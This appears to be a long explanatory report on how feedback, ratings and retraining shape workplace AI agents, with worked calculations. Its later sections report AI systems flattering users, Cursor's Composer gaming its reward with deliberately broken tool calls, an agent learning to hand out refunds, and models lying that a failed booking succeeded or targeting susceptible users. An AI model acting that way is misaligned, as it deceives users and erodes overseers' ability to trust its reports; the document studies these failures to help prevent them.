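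Time is a more useful measure if it covers the whole job. In one of GDPval's calculations, an expert reviews the model's work and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the account manager takes 40 minutes to write a report by hand and 3 minutes to review a draft, and has to redo 15% of the reports. The average is 3 + 0.15 × 40 = 9 minutes per report. But this counts only the faults she notices. If one report in 50 goes out with an error that takes two hours to fix, the average rises by 2.4 minutes, and that still leaves out the client's loss of confidence. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) similarly deducts marks in its tests for unwanted changes to a file that add to the user's "repair burden".

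A stricter method is an A/B test, in which the agency would send some clients reports from one version of the agent and other clients reports from another. Anthropic notes that these tests measure real outcomes but need enough users, and an agency with 20 clients has too few. If 10% of reports draw a complaint and each version writes 500 reports in a year, a difference of less than about four percentage points between the two complaint rates could easily be due to chance. That estimate is optimistic because it treats 50 complaints from one irritable client as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Ratings from users arrive sooner, but few people give them, and those who do are mostly reporting something serious.

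### Can an expert's taste be written down?

The best evidence that it can comes from Lee and colleagues. Ten scientists each proposed follow-ups to their own papers and set out in advance what a successful one would have to achieve. The researchers turned these conditions into rubrics. Later, the scientists read some of the AI-written papers without knowing which agent had produced them, and the researchers compared their comments with the automated grader's verdicts:

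| What the scientists commented on | Comments | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the grader agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its stated goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The scientists had described their requirements well enough for a machine to apply them to papers written later. Agreement on the stated goal may have been easier because the papers were so weak, with none of the 135 meeting every condition. Even so, the rubrics already covered 94% of the weaknesses, much more than we would expect if experts couldn't put their standards into words.

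On quality and impact, the grader matched fewer than half of the scientists' comments. In 18 cases the rubric had no relevant item. One scientist complained that a paper did "not tell a story". Optimists can reply that the researchers could add an item about storytelling, and that each complaint would improve the rubric.

The 20 comments that the rubric covered but the grader got wrong are harder to dismiss. One scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier research without showing how it had motivated the new work. The rubric had two items on this, and the grader passed both because the paper compared its method with earlier ones. The grader didn't recognise that these comparisons failed to explain the choice of method. The rubric expressed the scientist's taste, but a scientist was still needed to apply it. Better models may close some of this gap, and its size is uncertain because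 there were few comments, from only a handful of papers.

The people who set a standard also revise it as they see more work, so someone needs to be responsible for updating the rubric. For most of the account manager's reports, the agency could use the rubric and its graders to sort them, and have her grade a sample to check the results. Her judgement should remain the standard where her colleagues disagree so much that nobody can validate a grader, where the right answer depends on something she knows about the client that isn't in the files, or where a mistake could lose the account. A report to a client on the failure of its biggest campaign meets all three conditions. The agency can still use the rubric to reject a draft for a wrong figure, but a high score shouldn't be enough to send it.

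## How does employee feedback change an agent?

When the account manager corrects one report, she may also change the reports that follow. Suppose her agent begins a draft with "I hope you had a lovely weekend!" She deletes the sentence and tells the agent, "Never open with small talk." The effect depends on where that correction ends up:

| Where the correction goes | Who it affects | How soon | How long it lasts | Inspecting and undoing it |
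|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Her, on this task | At once | Until the conversation ends, or the agent loses track of it | She can reread the conversation and tell the agent otherwise |
| Standing instructions | Her, on every task | The next time the agent reads them | Until she changes them | She can read and delete the line |
| Stored memory | Her, wherever the product uses memory | Usually by the next conversation | Until she deletes it, or the product revises it | She can see saved notes, but inferences are harder to trace |
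| Shared company prompt or skill | Everyone who uses it | When its owner publishes the change | Until the owner changes it | Its owner can read it and restore an earlier version |
| Retraining of the model | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Hours to months | Until later training alters it | Nobody can find or remove the single correction |

### From a conversation to a standing rule

A language model produces each reply from the text it receives, which includes the conversation so far. A correction can therefore work immediately without changing the model, but it doesn't carry over to a new conversation and can lose its effect during a long one. In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 10 of the 16 people interviewed complained that chatbots lost track of the context.

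Standing instructions solve the first problem, because the product adds them to every new conversation. In Microsoft's Copilot, the account manager would type her rule into a box called "custom instructions". If she spends five seconds deleting the greeting from each of 1,000 reports a year, that adds up to 83 minutes, while writing the rule takes perhaps one minute. Coding agents often read a file in the project instead. A developer who constantly revised such a file told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it was "the most important asset", but most of the others relied on individual prompts. The model may still not follow a written rule, and another developer said that the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent.

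### How memory works

Memory also adds text to later conversations, but the product writes the text. Patton (2026), in *A closer look at Work IQ*, describes two kinds of memory in Copilot. Explicit memory stores what a user deliberately tells Copilot. If she asks it to remember that she dislikes the passive voice, it saves a note that she "prefers responses written in active voice". Implicit memory consists of details that Copilot infers from past chats and uses when they seem relevant to a request.

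Microsoft added these inferences from chat history in March 2026. In November, Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* announced that Copilot could also use what people create and refine in Word, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 apps to learn how they like to work. If the account manager deletes greetings for several weeks, Copilot might therefore stop writing them without being told to.

The stored note may be broader than she meant. Perhaps she objected to the greeting because this client had just announced redundancies. If the note leaves out the client, the other 19 clients also lose their greetings. According to Microsoft, Copilot merges related memories and updates old ones, so the wording can change again.

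Copilot displays "Memory updated" when it saves a preference, and the user can review and delete saved memories in the settings. Microsoft's *Copilot personalization and memory* explains that deleting a chat does not delete memories saved from it. Details that Copilot inferred from chats are harder to remove. They disappear within seven days, but only if the user deletes every chat in which the information appeared. To remove something completely, Microsoft advises deleting the saved memory and also turning off chat history.

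Administrators can search for and delete saved and inferred memories, but Microsoft's audit log does not record changes to memory. If the reports' tone changed in March, the agency could not use that log to find out which memory had changed, or when.

### When one person's correction reaches everyone

A skill is a set of reusable instructions that guides an agent through a particular task. If the agency adds "never open with small talk" to its weekly-report skill, every account manager's reports may change, including those for clients who like a friendly opening. The rule is easy to read and reverse, but someone should decide whether it belongs in the skill before it is added.

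Many corrections should not apply to everyone who uses an agent. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used an AI model to judge whether feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% of it should. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the recipe does not need to change for everyone else. A person who checked a sample of the model's judgments agreed with 86% of them.

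Retraining can spread a correction furthest. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so a correction about small talk, for example, can't be found and deleted like a line of text. The developer can return to an earlier version of the model, but that also removes everything else the model has learned since. A single correction among millions usually has very little effect.

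### What feedback leaves ambiguous

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user states on purpose, such as "Never open with small talk." Implicit feedback is a judgement the product infers from the user's behaviour, such as deleting the greeting without comment. Explicit feedback is usually clearer, but it can be ambiguous. The small-talk rule may not specify which clients it covers, or whether "Hi Sam" counts as small talk. A thumbs-down is also explicit, but it doesn't identify which part the user disliked.

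The account manager may have deleted the greeting without comment for at least three reasons. The greeting may have been an error, because the client was announcing redundancies. She may have changed her mind after an angry phone call from the client. Or she may habitually cut the first sentence of everything she sends. An agent should avoid repeating the error and might learn the habit, but it should not turn a reaction to one phone call into a rule.

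Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, used real conversation logs to test whether models could predict the changes that users would ask for, and found that some requests were inherently difficult to predict. An edit prompted by an angry phone call would be hard to predict in this way, since studying the draft would not reveal the call.

A developer also has to decide how training should use an edit. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three options. The model can learn to copy the edited version, which works badly if the user fixed only the worst sentence and left a mediocre report. It can learn to prefer the edited version to the original, which requires only that the edit improved the report. Or it can learn to reduce the amount of editing users do, though an edit's size is a poor guide to its importance.

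Misra and colleagues trained models in each of these ways, then chose among them by how much editing was needed in later tasks. Across a range of tests, this did better than relying on one method. However, the users were simulated, with underlying preferences for the model to discover. Real employees change their minds and sometimes edit carelessly.

A lack of response is even harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding tool that records a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds. A developer who looks away for that long to answer a question is recorded in the training data as having rejected the code.

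### Can a model learn from what people type?

Researchers disagree about how much feedback people give in ordinary conversation. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports a close reading of just over 100 conversations, which found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative. That figure is higher partly because the researchers counted rephrasing a request as feedback and took most of their conversations from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback.

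Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request. Training the model to earn more praise could therefore make it worse.

Training on the content of complaints improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Liu and colleagues also had a strong model rewrite answers with and without the user's complaint. An automated scorer rated the rewrite made with the complaint higher in 48% of cases when the scorer was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it wasn't.

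Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results partly reflect bad grading. They planted errors in 2,000 answers and had two models improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while the smaller one fixed 43% without and 78% with. In 205 cases, the larger model fixed the error only with feedback. When the researchers had an automated grader compare the two revisions in each of these cases, it chose the corrected one just 55% of the time.

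Results on real feedback were similar. The share of complaints fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. These results are less reliable because another model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Still, the planted errors are good evidence that a specific correction can give a model information it would otherwise miss. An agency that uses an automated grader to check whether feedback has helped should give the grader that feedback.

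### Training on preferences

Developers often train models on comparisons between two outputs. To turn these into scores, they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score, s, and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

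If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%.

The calculation also works in reverse, from choices to scores. Suppose account managers compare a report that opens with small talk to the same report without it, and they prefer the version without it in 80 of 100 comparisons. The difference in scores that best fits their choices is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as scores of 101.39 and 100, because only the difference matters. Like any side-by-side comparison, the scores can't show whether either report is good enough to send.

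Most pairs of outputs appear only once in real data, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict scores from the text. The developer adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The main model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer normally adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that learning to drop small talk doesn't damage the model's other behavior. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

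Direct preference optimisation, which Misra and colleagues use for edits, does without the separate reward model. It calculates an output's score from how much more likely the model has become to write it:

s = β × ln(probability now / probability before training)

Suppose training doubles the probability of the report without small talk and halves the probability of the other. If β, a setting the developer chooses, is 1, the difference in scores is ln 2 − ln ½ = 1.39. The formula then gives an 80% preference for the report without small talk, which matches the account managers' choices. With a smaller β, training would have to change the probabilities more to match those choices.

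Both methods usually treat people as if they shared one taste. If 80 account managers always dislike small talk and 20 always like it, the scores are the same as if all 100 disliked it 80% of the time. A model trained towards the higher score will tend to drop small talk for everybody. A personal preference like this usually belongs in the agent's instructions or memory for that person.

### Why ratings can mislead

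Ratings also depend on who bothers to give them. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. Users rate 2% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, and every rating is fair:

| | Outputs | Share that users rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 2% | 18 positive |
| Bad | 100 | 20% | 20 negative |

About 53% of the ratings (20 out of 38) are negative, although only 10% of the outputs are bad. This is selection bias, because the outputs people rate differ from the ones they don't. Eighty bad outputs receive no rating.

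The trend in ratings doesn't necessarily show whether an agent has improved. If users get tired of complaining and rate only five of 100 bad outputs, there will be five negative ratings and 18 positive ones. The negative share falls from 53% to 22%, so the agent appears much better even though its work is just as bad as before.

The agency can largely avoid this by randomly choosing which outputs people rate. If the account manager grades two random reports every Friday, she will have graded 100 by the end of the year. If 10% of all her reports are bad, her sample will contain about ten bad ones, give or take six. She can still flag other problems, but the agency should leave those out of its estimate of how many reports are bad.

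### Cursor's training on live responses

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of training models on what users do. The first, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025), describes Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next change to the code. The developer presses the Tab key to accept the change. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

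In Cursor's simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

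Cursor releases a version of the model, records which suggestions people accept, and adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It must release the new version before training further, because the method needs people's responses to the model's current behaviour. In 2025, each cycle took one and a half to two hours. Cursor says most other developers release new models only every few months.

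The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* described a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding model for agents. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it against a set of tests before release, all in about five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%.

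An A/B test is better evidence than a comparison with last month because it tests both versions with similar users and tasks. But Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and the first two gains are small. Users can also keep a flawed edit because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. Cursor also twice found Composer exploiting flaws in its reward.

An agency sends too few reports to use this method. Cursor says the signal it trains on is so noisy that it needs large batches, and in a quarter of a second Tab handles as many requests as the account manager's agent sends reports in a year. Longer tasks may give clearer feedback, because the user judges a finished result, but they give less of it. For now, the agency's practical options are written instructions, memory and shared skills.

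An agent's vendor might want to train its models on an employer's data along with other customers' data. In 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic told business customers that they did not train their general models on their prompts and files by default. Employers should check their current contract, including whether rating an answer allows the vendor to train on the conversation. Even if the vendor doesn't train on the data, the agent can still change through what it stores in memory.

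### Why employees stop giving feedback

All these methods need people willing to give feedback, and many soon give up. One person told Sharma and colleagues about stopping once a chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. Another abandoned a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Several found it quicker to accept a mediocre answer and fix it themselves. For the same reason, the account manager may be right to delete a greeting without explaining why.

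Sharma and colleagues identify four barriers to good feedback. The chatbot strays from the goal, so people restart the conversation instead of correcting the chatbot. They can't easily check its claims or whether it has followed their feedback. They know something is wrong but struggle to say what, and the chatbot doesn't ask. Their feedback also has too little detail, and is often just "try again". Some of the five less experienced users had not realised that they could give feedback at all.

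UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026) argues that employees also stop giving feedback when it seems to have no effect. After correcting the same fault three or four times, or reporting it and hearing nothing, they reasonably conclude that there is no point. This is a practitioner's argument rather than a study, but it is consistent with the interviews.

Some employers give people little chance to comment on AI. Benzing (2026), in *Research Drop*, analysed a Microsoft survey of 1,800 employees from July 2025. About a third of employees, and nearly half of those who didn't manage anyone, lacked adequate opportunities to give feedback on their experience of AI. Among people who used AI daily, 53% reported weekly requests for feedback inside the product, compared with 23% of monthly users. Benzing suggests that listening to employees and getting them to use AI reinforce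 each other, but daily users will also see more of these requests because they open the product more often.

Informal conversations and team meetings were the most common ways to give feedback in nearly every industry. The account manager may complain over lunch about the greetings, and the complaint won't reach the agent or whoever maintains the report skill. Benzing recommends passing such comments to the people who can act on them, then showing employees what changed.

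Better tools can also help people give feedback. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, which lets users comment on specific passages, undo a change and compare two versions side by side. If a user can't explain what is wrong, it asks questions until the complaint becomes a usable instruction. Twenty people completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. Each session lasted only about an hour, so the study could not show whether people would keep giving such feedback after months of weekly reports.

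## What goes wrong when an agent learns to win approval?

An agent can get plenty of feedback and still learn the wrong things from it. Developers use reviewers' approval as a stand-in for quality because it is easy to collect. Approval and quality usually go together, but reviewers sometimes accept bad work or reject good work. Training widens the gap between the two because it reinforces whatever wins approval, including habits that make the work worse.

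Suppose the account manager's agent writes two kinds of client report. In a cautious report, it points out uncertainties, such as the advertising platform and the spreadsheet showing different spending for Tuesday. In a confident report, it gives one total without mentioning any uncertainty.

| | Right | Approved | Wrong, per 1,000 reports | Rejected, per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 80% | 50 | 200 |
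| Confident | 88% | 92% | 120 | 80 |

An agent that learns to maximise approval will write only confident reports. Compared with an agent that writes only cautious ones, it will have 120 fewer reports rejected each year but get 70 more wrong.

The account manager's approvals can favour the less accurate style even if she checks carefully. Suppose she rejects every wrong report among the cautious ones. Only five in 100 are wrong, so if she rejects 20, 15 of those are correct, perhaps rejected because their caveats make them look unfinished. Suppose she also approves all 88 correct reports in every 100 confident ones. If she approves 92 in total, four of those are wrong, so she has caught eight of the 12 wrong reports. That is a much higher share than the 39% of silent defects that programmers caught.

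How far the agent shifts depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of preference training. It multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(k × d), where d is the difference between their rewards and k is the strength of the training. If the reward is the approval rate, d is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. For an agent that starts with equal numbers of cautious and confident reports, the results are:

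| Strength of training (k) | Confident reports | Approved | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 86.0% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 77% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| 30 | 97% | 91.7% | 88.2% |

Anyone who looked only at the approval rate would think that the agent was improving.

The agency could correct this by checking drafts against the advertising platform and deducting points for errors. If an approval earns 1 point and a wrong report loses c points, a cautious report scores 0.80 − 0.05c on average and a confident one 0.92 − 0.12c. The cautious style scores higher when c is above 0.12/0.07, or about 1.7. If the agency checks only a random tenth of the drafts, it needs to deduct about 17 points for each wrong report it finds.

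### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

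The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

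Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI removed the ratings and kept everything else. The ratings are a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change they explain.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But that test tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same thing that the training had rewarded, so it was a poor check on a model that had learned to please people.

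Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers instead of their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In its first account, it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. An agency that chose between two versions of an agent by comparing approval rates would repeat OpenAI's mistake on a smaller scale. It should at least ask someone who knows the clients to read a sample from each version, and treat "something feels off" as a reason to investigate.

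### Why people reward agreement

People often like sycophantic answers even when the answers do them no good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 2025 preprint of the same name describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version of a chatbot.

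People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore favour the sycophantic version.

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by leaving them with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. The most common severe form, which risked distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users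 had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline.

Most of the worrying conversations concerned relationships and other personal matters, and people choose which conversations to rate, so these figures may not apply to office work. But in one pattern uncomfortably close to office work, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appeared would have missed that regret.

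Preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

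Learning to win approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of it in models that had not yet received any feedback training, although a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce that result.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request rates the response, because she will tend to prefer answers that share her misconceptions. They haven't tested this, but the account manager is in that position. If she tells the agent that a campaign went well, she is poorly placed to notice that the report agrees with her too readily. A colleague who hasn't seen her request would be a better judge.

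Developers can also wait for delayed outcomes before they reward an agent, such as whether a client asked for a correction within a month. This would capture some of the regret that an immediate rating misses, but it helps only if clients are more likely to ask for corrections to bad work than to good work. Suppose all the reports go out, and clients eventually notice 60% of the errors in cautious reports, where they can use the caveats to decide what to check, but only 25% of those in confident ones. They will notice three errors per 100 reports of either kind (5 × 0.6 and 12 × 0.25). Penalising the agent for these errors would still leave confident reports with the higher reward, however large the penalty, so the agency would need to check some of the figures itself.

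### How Cursor's model gamed live feedback

An agent can also find flaws in how a developer turns feedback into rewards. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from when Cursor trained Composer on developers' live reactions.

Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call brought neither a reward nor a penalty. Its model, Composer, learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a broken call is worth 0. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken calls as failures.

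Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline. Clarifying questions are often valuable, so this behaviour could have passed for good judgement. If the agency scored its agent only on the reports it finished, the agent might learn to ask the account manager a question about every difficult client.

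Jackson and colleagues argue that this behaviour, which developers call reward hacking, is harder to get away with when the feedback comes from people who are trying to get work done. They see each attempt as a bug report that helps Cursor improve the reward. Their argument seems right for behaviour that gets in people's way, since developers soon notice an agent that won't edit their code. It is less reassuring about hidden defects, because developers can't report faults they haven't noticed.

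### The agent that learned to give refunds

An agent can start chasing good ratings without being retrained. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that recorded its past actions and their ratings. The agent consulted this record when it handled new requests. The researchers ran 100 rounds of simulated conversations and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds.

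The agent behaved consistently until round 60, when its performance on the safety test collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request, and had received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The customers were happy, but the company that would have paid for the refunds had no input into the ratings.

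To test this more systematically, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring people, so it suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models of the time chose the action with the best past ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases when they had the history and in none when they didn't.

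The experiments show that a few good ratings in an agent's memory can override its usual behaviour. But the researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, so the 60% doesn't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary work. Ten test requests also can't establish how suddenly an agent's behaviour typically changes.

Telling the models to treat memories as reference material and decide independently cut the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is still high. A fixed limit would be safer. If the account manager's agent noticed that clients reply warmly when it offers a discount, the agency could prevent it from offering one without her permission, whatever its memory suggested.

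### Learning whom to manipulate

An early result showed that this could get much worse when developers retrain a model on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Meta model on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

In one test, the model tried to book travel for a user, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the user really wanted to go.

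In another test, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the habits. Even when these susceptible users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else. This is the best strategy for winning approval if the model can tell the users apart. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the response they like and subtracts 1 for the other. Sound advice for everyone scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, encouragement for everyone scores −0.96, and giving each group what it likes scores 1.

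Because the model misbehaved with so few people, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

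Williams and colleagues told their simulated users what to reward, so the study can't show how many real people would reward the same things. It does show that an agent can learn a harmful strategy in training if some users reward it.

Later research found that a model may also change how it treats everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model to give emotional support to simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

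Before training, the model sided with the poster in 34% of cases where readers had found the poster at fault. This share rose by three to four points for each additional ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in the training. The model also sided more often with posters who weren't at fault, so it could still distinguish the two groups about as well as before.

Asking for honesty did little to prevent flattery. In the runs that included validation-seekers, the model sided with at-fault posters 13 points more often after training than before. When posters asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, the increase was still 11 points. An account manager who ends her request with "be brutally honest" may still get a flattering answer if the model's training included people who wanted reassurance.

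When Zhang and colleagues let the model see what each user wanted during training, it mostly targeted the validation-seekers, as in the earlier study. It took their side at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. The model may therefore harm a few users or all of them, depending on what it knows about them. This is one reason to be careful about what an agent stores. Common tests of sycophancy and empathy again failed to detect the change.

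*PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and real users in conversations with AI models. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while the real users were less sycophantic than the models. Experiments that rely on simulated users may therefore exaggerate how strongly people reward agreement.

### Making it costly to hide a failure

The booking agent lied because it had more to lose by admitting failure than by lying. A developer can change this by penalising concealed failures more heavily than admitted ones, but the penalty works only if somebody is likely to discover the concealed failures.

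Suppose the account manager's agent can't open this week's spreadsheet. It loses 1 point if it admits this. If it pretends that the old figures are current, it gains 1 point if nobody notices and loses p points if somebody does. If she catches the lie 20% of the time, lying scores 0.8 − 0.2p on average, so honesty scores better only if p is more than 9. If a program compares every report with the agent's log and catches 90% of lies, a penalty just above 1.2 is enough. The agency could also stop penalising honest failures. Honesty would then score better as long as the penalty for lying was above 4, even with a 20% chance of detection.

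Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against their raw logs. They also suggest giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they admit that they can't do them. The account manager could occasionally ask for a report on a client with no data for the week. But the booking test suggests that penalising one kind of concealment can push an agent towards another, so somebody also needs to read a few of the agent's conversations without looking for a particular fault.

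### Can poor oversight train agents to be harder to oversee?

Mitchell and colleagues propose that poor oversight and training could reinforce each other. A tired reviewer approves an agent's plan because it reads well. The developer treats her approval as a sign of success, so training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give reviewers less reason to look closely, so their approvals become even less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever reviewers approve plans they haven't checked carefully.

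They describe this as a potential loop, and the evidence for its parts is uneven:

| Step | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve flawed work | Planted-error experiments, in which people missed many mistakes | Well supported, but tiredness may not be the main cause |
| Their approvals enter training | Cursor and OpenAI have both trained models on users' reactions | True of some products, but unclear for most office agents |
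| Training favours work that wins approval, even if it is worse | The GPT-4o update and experiments with simulated users | Fairly well supported |
| The resulting work makes reviewers less careful | Mostly studies of chatbots and people's preferences | Conjecture |

Some evidence from real people supports the third step. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions. For the last step, the nearest evidence in *PRISM-X* is that sycophancy by a model predicted slightly more sycophancy from a real user in the next turn, and vice versa. But that happened within single conversations and didn't involve retraining or checking an agent's work. Each of the experiments and incidents above covers only part of the circle.

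It is also uncertain how much a reviewer's condition affects training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider paid raters who work under stress, perhaps because they have to read distressing material. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of ratings come from stressed raters, and that stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one kind of answer. An otherwise even split between two answers would become 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the difference, because the stressed raters all lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about raters who compare AI answers, and that nobody has measured the size of the effect.

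The conjecture is serious enough to justify checking approvals before anyone trains on them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that preference training can support oversight only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of how well people review. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch is one such measure. If the account manager misses both errors a colleague planted in Friday afternoon's reports, the agency could leave that afternoon's other approvals out of any training data or have a second person check them.

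They also propose testing for the loop more directly by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. Such a change could still have an innocent explanation, like easier work late in the day, so the agency would need to compare similar reports before blaming the agent.

### When usage is the target

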